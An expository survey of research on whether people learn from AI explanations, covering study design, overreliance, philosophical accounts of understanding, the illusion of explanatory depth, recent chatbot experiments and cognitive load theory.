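# Learning from AI explanations: cognitive load, deliberation and the conditions for understanding

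## What it means to learn from AI advice

A person learns from AI advice when working with an AI system's suggestions improves what they can do alone. People now get such suggestions in medicine, education, business and other fields, often with reasons attached. Some users learn from the reasons, while others take the answer without learning from it. Researchers in human-computer interaction have run many of the experiments on this difference. They draw heavily on educational psychology, and also on an older debate among philosophers about what understanding is.

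Suppose a person looks at pictures of two meals, a turkey sandwich and a salad with avocado, and has to say which contains more fat. A program marks the salad as its choice and shows a one-line reason: "Avocados are a significant source of fat." The experiments in Gajos and Mamykina's *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) used questions like this one, and the line about avocados comes from that paper.

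The program is a decision aid, a system that advises a person who makes the final decision. Its choice of the salad is a recommendation, and the line about avocados is an explanation. A recommendation shown with reasons for it is an explained recommendation. A person relies on the program when its choice determines their answer. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish reliance, a behaviour that an observer can record, from trust, an attitude. People can distrust a system and still rely on it because they have no better option.

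A week later, the same person might pick out the guacamole at a buffet as the fatty dish without the program's help. This would be incidental learning, because they learned about nutrition as a by-product of doing a task, without setting out to study it. Gajos and Mamykina note that such learning is common at work, where colleagues who help each other with hard decisions pick up facts and strategies. The hope is that advice from a machine has the same side effect.

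### Three outcomes that come apart

A developer who claims that the meal program works could mean that people choose correctly more often while using it (accuracy with the aid), that they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong (judgement about the aid), or that they choose better afterwards with no AI available (unaided performance). These are separate quantities, and a study that measures only one of them leaves the others unknown.

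Raees and Papangelis use "appropriate reliance" for the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Agreement with an accurate system is poor evidence of this ability, because someone who accepts every suggestion from a program that is right nine times in ten will score 90% without exercising any judgement. Researchers usually test for it by having people answer first, then showing them the advice and letting them change their answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the possibilities. A person with a right answer who gets wrong advice can keep the answer or change it, and so can a person with a wrong answer who gets right advice. Overreliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong. If the first answer and the advice agree, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the program.

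An invented example shows how much the outcomes can differ. Two groups answer eight meal questions in each of three rounds. One group works alone throughout. The other sees a program's recommendations with explanations in the middle round and accepts all of them, although two of the eight are wrong.

| Average score out of 8 | Before, unaided | Middle round | After, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone throughout | 4 | 4 | 5 |
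| Sees explained recommendations in the middle round | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The aid raises the middle score by half, to 6. Users' judgement contributes nothing to this gain, since 6 is the program's own score. Their unaided performance afterwards is the same as it would have been after practice alone.

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, had people finish games of Othello, a board game won by holding the most discs. Players with a chat assistant averaged 27.26 discs at the end of the assisted game, compared with 21.52 for players without one. In two later games without the assistant, the first group's lead was 0.25 discs, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among players who had used the assistant, those who did best with it tended to do worse without it. That correlation does not establish that the help caused the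 later weakness, because players chose how to use the assistant.

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) measured all three outcomes in one experiment, in which 628 people picked the best of seven exercises for fictitious characters. People given ordinary explained recommendations chose correctly 58% of the time, against about 31% for people without AI. On the unaided test afterwards, the two groups scored 39% and 32% respectively, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though a modest real gain remains possible. When the recommendation was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time. That somewhat overstates the AI's influence, because the researchers chose wrong suggestions that matched the mistake untrained people were most likely to make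 anyway. Accuracy on those same questions is a cleaner measure of the harm, and it was 29% without AI and 14% across all the groups that had it.

Reducing overreliance on AI advice does not necessarily help people learn from it. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) found practically no correlation between overreliance and learning (r = 0.008). In their larger experiment, people low in need for cognition (a lasting tendency to enjoy effortful thinking) both learned more and accepted more wrong advice when they saw explanations alone than when they saw explained recommendations. This finding rests on one subgroup and only just reaches significance, but there is a plausible reason for it: a person can think hard about a misleading explanation and be persuaded by it.

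### The three-phase test

Researchers measure learning by testing people without AI, letting them work with it, and then testing them again without it. The difference between the two unaided scores is the learning gain. The final questions have to be new, because otherwise people could score well by remembering particular answers. Gajos and Mamykina therefore wrote three questions for each fact about nutrition, one per phase. Transfer is using what one has learned on new problems. It is near when the problems resemble the practised ones and far when they differ.

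A test cannot isolate what people have learned if they can still use the AI while taking it. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pools ten studies of programming courses, and in some of them students could use the AI during the assessment. The pooled effect is small and uncertain (0.14 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.18 to 0.47). It is also hard to interpret, because it mixes what students had learned with what the AI did for them.

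Even a well-designed three-phase test shows little without a control group that never has the AI, because people improve with practice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave people puzzles that involved putting six objects in order from a set of clues. Each solved puzzle earned one point. Participants had no help in the first and last phases, but in the 20-minute middle phase some could give up a fraction of a point to have the program reveal one object's position. Participants who never used that help went from 2.03 correctly placed objects per minute to 3.86, a rise of 90% from practice and feedback alone.

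People with cheap access to AI help improved by 1.32 objects per minute, which would look like successful teaching if the group with no AI had not improved by 1.95. The evidence for a true difference between the two groups is weak (p < 0.10 on a one-sided test), but it doesn't suggest that access to the AI helped. Wu and colleagues also predicted final scores from middle-phase scores, and the predictions were too high for people who had used the AI.

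Comparing the same people before and after a new tool arrives can make the tool look harmful when something else has changed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an observational study of colonoscopy in several centres. Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Lost skill could explain the drop, but so could a change in patients or workload, and the before-and-after figures are not enough to tell which.

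Random assignment to the two groups deals with most such worries, provided that the researchers then treat both groups alike. Equal treatment was a problem in the first fractions experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with an AI could pass that bar by copying. They also excluded people who failed an attention check. These exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so the AI group probably kept more of its weak solvers. On the final unaided problems, the AI group solved 57% and the control group 74%. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues screened everyone with an unaided pre-test, and the AI group solved 71% against the control group's 77%. The gap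 was still statistically significant, but less than half as large in standard deviations.

Experiments with a control group and an unaided final test have had mixed results. The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes effects on unaided ability ranging from clearly negative to clearly positive. The trials surveyed in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) include null results and a clear gain. In one trial, two groups with AI did better than the control group on the exercise but no better on a supervised knowledge test. In another, unrestricted AI tutoring raised scores on an unaided exam by 0.34 standard deviations.

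### Normalized change

Raw gains are awkward to compare, because a person who starts with 7 right out of 8 can gain only one point while a person who starts with 2 can gain six. Physics teachers met this problem early. PhysPort's *Normalized gain*, a guide to scoring concept tests, traces the usual remedy to Richard Hake, who in 1998 divided the amount a class had learned by the amount it could have learned. That measure handles falling scores badly. Marx and Cummings (2007), in *Normalized change*, proposed dividing a gain by the largest possible gain and a loss by the largest possible loss. With scores written as fractions of the maximum:

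- if the score rises, c = (post − pre) / (1 − pre)
- if the score falls, c = (post − pre) / pre
- if the score stays the same, c = 0

A person who gets 4 of 8 questions right before and 6 of 8 after has pre = 0.5 and post = 0.75, so c = 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, meaning they gained half of the knowledge they were missing. If the same person falls to 2 of 8, then post = 0.25 and c = −0.25 / 0.5 = −0.5, meaning they lost half of what they knew. Moving from 6 to 7 also gives c = 0.5, because the person gains one of the two correct answers they were missing.

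On short tests, normalized change (c) can show a gain where there was no learning. Someone whose knowledge never changes might score 6 on one test and 7 on the other. If the 7 comes second, c is 0.5, and if it comes first, c is about −0.14. The average over the two orders is an apparent gain of 0.18, due entirely to chance. For people who score below half, chance produces an apparent loss instead. A group without AI is subject to the same distortion, which is one more reason to include one. After explained recommendations about meals, Gajos and Mamykina's participants had an average normalized change of 0.206, only slightly higher than the 0.189 the same people had for nutrition facts on which they received no AI help and were told only whether their answers were right.

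### The argument in five premises

The belief that explained recommendations teach people is seldom spelled out as an argument. Written out in full, it holds that an explained recommendation teaches its user if five things are true:

1. The user can hold the explanation in mind. One line about avocados is easy to keep in view beside two plates, whereas a page of nutritional data may not be.
2. The user thinks about the explanation. Someone who sees the salad marked as the answer can click on it and never read the reason.
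3. The user reasons with it. That means going from "avocados are fatty" to "so this salad has more fat than that sandwich", and later to the guacamole.
4. The explanation is true and addresses what the user gets wrong. The line helps a person who thinks that all vegetables are lean. It does little for a person who knows about avocados and misjudges the size of the portion.
5. The user keeps doing all this when easier help is at hand, such as a chat assistant that will simply name the meal.

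Together, the premises are meant to be sufficient for learning. If one fails, the argument gives no reason to expect learning, although people may still learn in other ways, as the puzzle solvers did through practice. The premises depend on different things. Whether a reader can take in an explanation depends on its length and layout and on the reader's prior knowledge. Whether the explanation is true depends on the system, and whether people keep thinking depends partly on what else they could be doing. A design change that helps satisfy one premise can therefore undermine another. For example, a longer explanation may address the user's actual mistake but be too much to take in.

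For the same reason, a result of "no learning" does not show which premise failed. The people in the exercise experiment who saw ordinary explanations may have skipped them, or may have read them and found an answer to a question they did not have. Distinguishing these possibilities requires experiments that vary one condition and hold the rest constant. The fifth premise is especially hard to test that way, because most experiments on decision aids fix the form of the help and give participants no easier option. Liu and colleagues' fraction problems were an exception, because participants could type "answer?" and receive the solution.

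## Understanding and the feeling of understanding

After reading the line about avocados, a person can know that the salad has more fat than the sandwich, and know why. Whether they also understand why is a separate question, and philosophers disagree about how far understanding goes beyond knowing. This disagreement matters for decision aids because a program can always state a reason, but it is unclear what the reader gains from it.

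### From knowing a reason to understanding it

Boyd's *Testifying Understanding* quotes the philosopher Alison Hills's list of six abilities. For Hills, understanding why something is so means having the link between the fact and its reason under one's control, and this control consists of these abilities. She writes p for the fact, q for the reason, and p′ and q′ for a similar fact and a similar reason.

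| Hills's ability | In the meal task |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why p | Read the line about avocados and see how it bears on the choice |
| Explain why p in one's own words | Tell a friend why the salad is the fattier meal |
| Conclude p from q | Learn that the salad contains avocado, and work out that it probably has more fat |
| Conclude p′ from q′ | Learn that a burrito comes with guacamole, and work out that it is probably fattier than a plain one |
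| Given p, supply q | Learn that the salad is fattier, and name the avocado |
| Given p′, supply q′ | Learn that a burrito is surprisingly fatty, and suspect the guacamole |

A user who remembers the program's line word for word can recite it when a friend asks why the salad is the fattier meal. The user will seem able to explain the fact, but reciting the line takes only memory. The user also has not shown that they can get from the reason to the conclusion, because the program marked the salad before they had to work anything out. If the kitchen then moves the avocado from the salad to the sandwich, a user who has memorized "the salad, because avocados are a significant source of fat" may well choose the salad again and give the same reason.

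This user knows that avocados are fatty but can't apply that reason to a new pair of meals. Only the abilities in Hills's list that involve p′ and q′ require applying a reason to a new case, so a test with new questions comes closer to measuring understanding than asking the user to restate the explanation.

Other philosophers describe the same control differently. Boyd quotes Stephen Grimm, who says that grasping how a system works includes anticipating how a change in one part would affect the others, which is what the moved avocado requires. Kareem Khalifa ties grasping to reliable judgement about which of several possible explanations is correct. If Khalifa is right, understanding should also protect people from overreliance, since a user who understands could recognize a bad reason when the program offers one.

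Hills also holds that nobody can understand why p unless p is true. On this view, a user who became fluent with a false explanation and confidently applied it to many meals would still not understand. Catherine Elgin and Linda Zagzebski doubt that understanding always requires truth. The dispute matters less for a study of learning, because a false explanation will usually lead its user to wrong answers on new questions.

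### Whether telling can pass on understanding

Philosophers use "testimony" for anything a person learns from someone else's word, from a textbook to a stranger's directions. An explained recommendation resembles testimony, with a program in the speaker's place. The abstract of a 2022 talk to Oxford's Jowett Society (2022) gives the name "default view" to the position that testimony can transmit knowledge but not understanding. The argument for it runs as follows:

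1. By accepting a trustworthy speaker's word, a hearer can come to know that something is so, and even that it is so for a certain reason.
2. To understand why it is so, the hearer must also grasp how the fact depends on the reason.
3. Grasping means exercising one's own abilities, which nobody else can do on the hearer's behalf.
4. Accepting a speaker's word does not exercise those abilities.
5. Testimony can therefore give knowledge, but at most it gives the materials for understanding.

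A much-discussed case supports the claim about knowledge. Jenny, a tourist, arrives at a Chicago railway station and gets directions to the Sears Tower from the first passer-by she approaches. She now knows where the tower is, although she owes this knowledge mostly to the passer-by. Duncan Pritchard's example of a house fire supports the claim about understanding. A father tells his young son that the house burned down because of faulty wiring. The son believes him and so knows why it burned down, but he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, and Pritchard concludes that he does not understand why the house burned down. Zagzebski allows only that a good teacher can sometimes "recreate the conditions that produce understanding".

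Sliwa (2015), in *Understanding and Knowing*, rejects the fire case's assumption that father and son learn the same thing from the same words. The father knows that frayed cables can throw sparks, that people sometimes burn houses for the insurance, and that heaters and cigarettes start fires. When he hears "faulty wiring", he can rule out arson and the heater, and can go on to ask whether the insulation had worn away. His son can perhaps rule out only that somebody did it on purpose. On Sliwa's view, understanding why something happened is knowing why it happened, so the father understands the fire better because he knows more about it.

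This commits Sliwa to saying that the son understands a little. She replies that if he has no notion of what wiring is, he doesn't know why the house burned down either. He knows only that something the grown-ups call "faulty wiring" caused the fire. She uses the same distinction to explain why people will say that someone knows why a thing happened but doesn't understand why. In such cases, "knows why" can mean only that the person knows a certain sentence is true.

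Boyd grants that nobody can give another person a grasp of the connections, but denies that grasping them always takes extra work. Some things are so easy that making sense of the words is enough. Someone who has seen a video game before understands how to play Pong after hearing that the way to play is to move the paddle so that it hits the square. What counts as easy also depends on the hearer. In Boyd's example, an experienced boxer hears that beating a left-hander is like beating a right-hander, except that she has to counter the left. She may need nothing more, because the new information fits into connections she already grasps. A beginner who heard the same sentence would still have to think hard or get into the ring.

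A defender of the default view can reply that in these cases the boxer's understanding came from her training and the sentence only triggered it. The reply has some force, since she plainly had most of the understanding already. But it reduces the disagreement to whether the training or the sentence deserves the credit, which matters less to a designer than what the hearer can do afterwards. The default view still has defenders, including Tanigawa (2025), who calls it pessimism in *Can Understanding Be Transmitted by Testimony?*

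The positions all imply that a one-line AI explanation will leave beginners with little they can use elsewhere, but they differ on the remedy. If the default view is right, the designer should get users to work out the connection themselves, because no wording can do it for them. If Sliwa is right, supplying the missing background facts itself deepens understanding, so adding how much fat half an avocado contains improves the explanation, provided the reader takes it in. On Boyd's view, the value of an explanation depends on who reads it, so "dressed with tahini" may be enough for a dietitian but not for someone who has never heard of tahini and needs a lesson.

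Boyd assumes for the sake of argument that a speaker must understand something to pass on that understanding, and unlike a father or a passer-by, a program that displays stored sentences about avocados presumably understands nothing. But Boyd adds that on Jennifer Lackey's account hearers learn from a speaker's words, not the speaker's state of mind, and sees no reason why understanding could not come from words too. If Lackey is right, an AI's lack of understanding does not in itself stop people from gaining understanding from its words.

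Hills and Sliwa also disagree about whether someone can gain knowledge from an unreliable source, which is a separate problem for AI explanations. Hills imagines a school that hands out textbooks that are all wildly inaccurate except one. A student who gets the correct copy by chance reads that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and concludes that he was evil. Hills thinks that the student understands why Stalin was evil but doesn't know why, since the student could so easily have read something false. Sliwa answers that it sounds contradictory to say that someone understands why a drug works but doesn't know why, and that a detective who spots the decisive clue only by luck still knows who committed the murder. Someone who gets a correct explanation from a chatbot that is often wrong is in much the same position as Hills's student. Sliwa's comparison with the detective supports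 calling the result knowledge if the explanation gives reasons that the user can check, because the user has then found good evidence by luck. The support is much weaker if the user has only the chatbot's word.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

None of these philosophers claims that people can reliably tell whether they understand something. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people are poor judges of how well they understand the way things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. Then they wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items. They answered a question that only someone who knew the mechanism could get right,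 read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People rated their understanding of how devices work higher before writing explanations than afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth, and later researchers have found it in children and experts as well as novice adults. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms, such as zippers and can openers, than for facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. If people had lowered their ratings only out of modesty after a hard test, the drop would not obviously be larger for mechanisms.

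*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* offers an explanation of why mechanisms are special. People who can operate a device mistake this ability for knowing how its parts produce the result, and the everyday question "How does this work?" can refer to either. Similarly, a user who knows what the program recommends and how to act on it may think they know why the recommendation is right.

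*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion also arises because people believe they already know whatever a search engine or an AI could easily supply, and predicts that it will grow as access becomes easier. The prediction is plausible, but Rozenblit and Keil's experiments do not test it, because their participants gave their first ratings before receiving any explanation. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* extends Rozenblit and Keil's idea to people who watch an explanation, and argues that they are particularly likely to overestimate what they have understood. Recent studies of chatbots give more direct evidence, because they measure both how much people think they have learned and how well they do on a test.

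### Confidence after political conversations

*Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) analysed 397 conversations in which 152 people in the United States and India discussed political issues, such as crime or air quality, with a chatbot. The researchers gave the chatbot a set of news articles and told it to act as a tutor without giving final answers. Participants answered knowledge questions and rated their confidence before and after the conversation. They typed about five messages per conversation, and the chatbot wrote roughly seven times as many words as they did.

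The researchers calculated what proportion of the chatbot's output in each conversation was explanation. Confidence rose more in conversations with a higher proportion (z = 4.58, where z is an estimate divided by its standard error and values beyond about ±2 count as statistically significant). The users' own insight, which the researchers measured by counting words such as "realize" and "understand" in their messages, accounted for part of this association but not all of it.

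For knowledge, Furniturewala and colleagues looked for a route through cognitive engagement, a score based on words that signal reasoning, doubt or certainty. Such an indirect effect is the product of two quantities:

indirect effect = a × b

Here a is the change in users' engagement that goes with more explanation, and b is the change in knowledge gain that goes with more engagement. The statistic is negative (z = −2.25), so more explanation went with a smaller gain in knowledge through its link with engagement. The paper's conclusion that explanatory richness "contributes to learning" by shaping engagement makes this sound like a benefit.

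Because the product is negative, either a or b must be negative, but not both. If a is negative, users wrote less thoughtfully when the chatbot explained more, and learned less as a result. If b is negative, users wrote more words of reasoning and doubt when the chatbot explained more, but those who used more of these words learned less. This could be because the engagement score includes tentative language, which may reflect confusion as well as thought. The paper's discussion does not address the negative sign, and neither possibility supports the claim that richer explanations improve learning.

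The results also do not establish that explanations did harm. The overall association between explanation and knowledge gain was negative but not significant (z = −1.64, p = 0.10). The amount of explanation was not randomly assigned, so the chatbot may have explained more to people who were struggling or had little to contribute. The final survey also repeated the knowledge questions from the first, making it a weaker test than one with new questions.

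Longer conversations went with larger knowledge gains among users who expressed a lot of insight or felt capable of understanding politics. Among users low on either measure, knowledge gains did not clearly vary with length. Furniturewala and colleagues rightly treat all these findings as associations.

### Four assistants compared

Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, did assign people at random. Their 85 participants, most of them students, each used one of four assistants:

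- a standard chatbot that gave a full answer at once
- an explain-back assistant that answered, told users to put the answer in their own words, and corrected what they wrote
- a contrastive assistant that presented counterarguments and common misconceptions, with questions that users could skip
- a guided-hints assistant that split the problem into steps and nudged users towards the next one, withholding the solution at first

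Each participant had 6 to 8 minutes to learn an academic concept and 10 to 15 minutes to solve a logic puzzle about coins and a balance scale. After each task, they rated their own understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher graded out of 3 for the concept and out of 4 for the puzzle.

Users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 on average. They had the lowest graded scores of the four groups on both tasks, 1.90 out of 3 and 1.40 out of 4. The explain-back group gave the lowest self-ratings, 4.32, but had the highest score on the concept, 2.36 out of 3. The table shows how far each of the other designs outscored the standard chatbot, in standard deviations, with p-values corrected for multiple comparisons.

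| Assistant | Concept | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Explain-back | 0.74 (p = 0.073) | 0.70 (p = 0.097) |
| Contrastive | 0.32 (p = 0.970) | 0.74 (p = 0.080) |
| Guided hints | 0.56 (p = 0.254) | 1.14 (p = 0.002) |

Users given guided hints learned the most on the puzzle, and this is the only significant difference in the table. All six estimates favour the alternatives over the standard chatbot, but with about 21 people per group the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. On the concept, the evidence that any design beat the standard chatbot is weak. The hints group rarely pressed the buttons for a hint or a full solution (the median number of presses was zero), so the benefit probably came from the step-by-step conversation. That group also sent significantly more messages on the puzzle than users of the standard chatbot.

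The experiment's design also limits what can be concluded about learning. Participants took no test beforehand and no group worked without AI, so the scores allow a comparison between assistants but don't measure how much anyone learned. The open question came straight after each task, so later retention is unknown. The three redesigned assistants also gave shorter answers than the standard chatbot and offered quizzes and summaries that it lacked. Either difference could account for some of the gap.

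### Why a rating cannot replace a test

Developers often ask users whether an explanation was clear or helpful, partly because asking takes little effort. A question about clarity covers, at best, the first ability on Hills's list, following an explanation that someone else gives. It doesn't show whether the user could restate the reason or apply it to a different meal. Users also tend to answer before they have tried to use the explanation, and Rozenblit and Keil's participants overestimated their understanding at that stage. Having users write out the reason first would probably make their ratings more realistic, but the developer could then grade what they wrote instead of relying on the ratings.

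In Eleftheriou and colleagues' experiment, scores on the puzzle differed significantly between the four assistants, but ratings of trust (p = 0.89) and user experience (p = 0.36) did not. In Buçinca and colleagues' exercise experiment, people's sense of their own competence did not track what they had learned. Ratings can still help to predict whether people will come back, since a tool that leaves people feeling less capable may lose them, as Eleftheriou and colleagues warn.

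Inflated ratings are good enough for comparing two explanations only if users overestimate their understanding equally for both, and the concept task gives reason to doubt that they do. Of the four assistants, the explain-back design ranked last on how well users thought they understood but first on their graded answers. With groups this small the exact order could be chance, but a developer who had collected only the ratings could not have noticed the conflict.

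## Cognitive load

The first premise of the argument is that the user can hold the explanation in mind, since an explanation cannot teach someone who cannot take it in. Educational psychologists have studied this condition since the 1980s in cognitive load theory. Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its presentation place on working memory, where people keep and combine the information they are currently using.

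### Working memory, schemas and interacting elements

Working memory can combine only a few new items at once, commonly estimated at about four, and loses them within seconds if attention moves elsewhere. In *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, Sweller, van Merriënboer and Paas (2019) write that these limits disappear for information already stored in long-term memory. Psychologists call an organised piece of stored knowledge a schema. A dietitian who sees "with guacamole" on a menu can use a single schema to recognise that it may add a lot of fat, while a beginner has to work this out by combining several items: guacamole is mostly avocado, avocado is fatty, and the portion may be large.

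Sweller (2016), in *Working Memory, Long-term Memory, and Instructional Design*, adds the assumption that humans evolved to acquire general abilities, and so pick them up without instruction, but did not evolve to learn the specialised subjects that schools and professions teach. Most decision aids deal with such subjects, including nutrition, lending and radiology.

In cognitive load theory, load depends on element interactivity, which is the number of elements a person has to process together and how far they depend on one another (summarised in Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026, *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*). The amount of information is therefore a poor guide to load. A student can learn twenty foreign nouns one at a time, but has to consider all the symbols in a four-symbol equation together, because a change to one affects the rest.

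The theory distinguishes intrinsic load, which comes from the complexity of the material for a particular learner, from extraneous load, which comes from the way someone has presented it. The two add up, and the total has to fit within the learner's capacity:

intrinsic load + extraneous load ≤ working-memory capacity

In 1998 Sweller, van Merriënboer and Paas added a third kind of load, germane load, which was the useful effort of building schemas. Some changes to teaching materials, such as more varied practice problems, had raised the effort that students reported and also improved their learning. The theory could not explain this while it treated all load from the design of materials as harmful.

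Sweller later dropped the idea that germane load is a separate quantity added to intrinsic and extraneous load. He redefined it as the share of working memory that a learner devotes to the material's intrinsic load. *Cognitive load theory* (Paas, van Gog and Sweller, 2010) introduced a journal issue that discussed such reinterpretations. On this view, a simpler layout can free capacity, but the learner still has to use that capacity on the material.

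### Counting the elements in a loan decision

Suppose a bank's program recommends rejecting a loan. The program assigns points to eight facts about the applicant, with positive points favoring approval and negative points favoring rejection, and recommends approval if the total is above zero. The numbers here are invented.

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed payments | −30 |
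| Size of the loan | −18 |
| Dependants | −4 |
| Time at current address | −2 |
| Income | +22 |
| Years in current job | +9 |
| Savings | +6 |
| Partner's income | +5 |
| **Total** | **−12** |

A loan officer who wants to check that these weights support the rejection has to combine all eight, because each one affects the total. Eight interacting elements are about twice what working memory can handle. With a pen, the officer can keep a running total and consider only that total and the next number. An officer who wants only the main reason can look for the largest negative number and stop at "missed payments". The load therefore depends on the reader's goal as well as on the chart.

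Suppose the program replaces the chart with one sentence: "Rejected because the applicant has missed several payments." The officer has to connect only the missed payments, the risk that the applicant will miss more, and the rejection, and these three elements fit easily in working memory. But the officer can't tell that the size of the loan was also decisive. Without the 18 negative points for loan size, the total would have been +6 and the program would have recommended approval. An officer who learns "missed payments mean rejection" will get the next case wrong if the applicant has the same record but wants a much smaller loan.

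Grouping the facts can lower the load without removing the interactions. Income, partner's income and savings add up to +33, job and address to +7, the loan and dependants to −22, and the payment record is −30. The reader then has four elements to combine, and the total is still −12. An experienced officer probably groups the facts this way from memory, and a designer could print the groups for everyone else.

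The design of a chart also adds cognitive load. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) tested a bar chart of signed weights for loan applications. A positive weight supported the AI's prediction, whether that was acceptance or rejection. When the AI predicted rejection, a positive weight therefore counted against the applicant, so readers had to keep the prediction in mind to interpret each bar. To help them, Cau and Spano used purple for rejection and green for acceptance. Having to reverse the signs is extraneous load, because it makes the chart harder to read without the loan itself being any more complicated.

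Readers differ on whether they prefer all the reasons or only the decisive ones. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn and Alikhani (2025) gave people written scenarios, including one about a retired woman whose bank refuses her a loan, and had them rate six styles of explanation. Some styles covered all the causes and others only the decisive few. No style was best overall, and ratings varied with the situation and the cognitive load people experienced.

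### Worked examples

The theory's best-known result concerns worked examples in algebra, which are problems printed together with the steps of their solutions. Sweller and Cooper proposed in 1985 that students should study worked examples in place of some of the problems they would normally solve. Matuschak, in published notes on the paper, traces the idea to earlier studies of chess players, which suggested that expertise depends on acquiring schemas, and to earlier studies of discovery learning and puzzles, which suggested that searching for a solution makes acquiring them slower.

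A beginner solving (a + b)/c = d for a without a method has to keep in mind the equation, the goal, the difference between them and the moves that might reduce that difference. The beginner may find the answer this way but have little capacity left to notice that the same two moves solve all equations of this shape. A worked example shows the moves, first a + b = cd and then a = cd − b, so the student only has to see how each line follows from the one before.

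Sweller and Cooper tested worked examples in four experiments. Students took considerably less time to study the examples than to solve conventional problems. Afterwards, those who had studied examples solved problems faster and made fewer mathematical errors, but only on problems with the same structure as the examples. Sweller and Cooper concluded that beginners hold algebra rules in a limited number of schemas, and that extracting the general rules may take much more practice on a wider range of problems.

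In Barbieri and colleagues' 2023 meta-analysis of experiments in mathematics, worked examples had an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations. That is a substantial effect for a change in homework, but it partly reflects how hard it is for beginners to solve problems with no help. When researchers have compared worked examples with tutoring software that gives hints and feedback on each step, the examples have usually reduced study time but have improved learning less consistently.

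Explained recommendations and worked examples both show a problem, an answer and a reason. A worked example also sets out every step, and in the usual design the student then solves a similar problem alone. A decision aid often gives only one fact in support of its answer, then supplies the answer to the next case too. The evidence on worked examples therefore supports aids that show their steps and let users try the next case unaided. It is much less informative about aids that only add a line of text beside the recommended choice.

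### Layout and expertise

The split-attention effect occurs when readers have to combine two separate sources that don't make sense alone. A common example is a diagram with a numbered key, where the reader has to look up a number and remember its meaning while searching for the right part of the diagram. Putting the labels on the diagram removes the search. In Cau and Spano's experiment, participants could read definitions of the loan attributes by moving the mouse over a button. This keeps the screen tidy, but the reader has to remember each definition while reading the chart.

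The redundancy effect occurs when people can understand one source by itself but are also given a second source that repeats it. They spend mental capacity checking one against the other and gain no information. A paragraph listing the eight weights below a chart that already shows them is likely to have this effect on readers who can interpret the chart. For readers who cannot, the paragraph is not redundant, and removing it would do harm.

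Guidance that helps novices can burden experts, which is known as the expertise reversal effect. Novices lack the schemas they need to work out what to do next, so detailed steps save them from searching. Experts already have these schemas, and they use up mental capacity reconciling the printed steps with what they know. The review *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance* (2012) describes experienced technical trainees who learned less than expected from instruction that was otherwise very effective.

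A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod found that learners with little prior knowledge did better with more assistance, by about half a standard deviation, while learners with more knowledge did better with less, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports that the analysis covered 176 effect sizes from 60 studies, with almost 6,000 participants. A hospital that shows trainees and senior radiologists the same explanation should therefore not expect it to suit both. Teachers often deal with this problem by fading, or leaving out more of the worked steps as the student improves. A decision aid could do the same if it kept track of what its user can do alone.

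### The critics

de Jong (2009), in *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design*, credits the theory with advancing educational research considerably, but criticises its concepts, its methods and its application.

The conceptual problem is clearest with germane load. Suppose a teacher adds questions to a worked example and students report more effort. A researcher can call the added load germane if scores rise and extraneous if they fall, so the theory predicts neither result. Dropping germane load as a separate quantity removes the most obvious version of this problem. But a researcher who reduces the load and finds no learning can still say that the learners did not use the capacity they had gained. That claim is testable only if the researcher measures what the learners did with that capacity.

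Measurement is weak throughout this research. Many studies rely on a single question about mental effort, which people answer on a numerical scale after the task. Someone who gives a high rating may mean that the material was hard, that they tried hard or that they did badly. The scale also has no point that marks overload, so a researcher can find that one layout demanded more effort than another without knowing whether either exceeded the learner's capacity.

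Newer questionnaires measure the kinds of load separately, with mixed success. In *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics*, Hahn, Falkenberg and colleagues (2026) used one whose extraneous-load items had a reliability of only 0.56. Researchers commonly look for at least 0.7, and 1 would mean that the items agree perfectly. One germane-load item had students rate whether the session had "really enhanced" their understanding, and such self-ratings of learning are often wrong.

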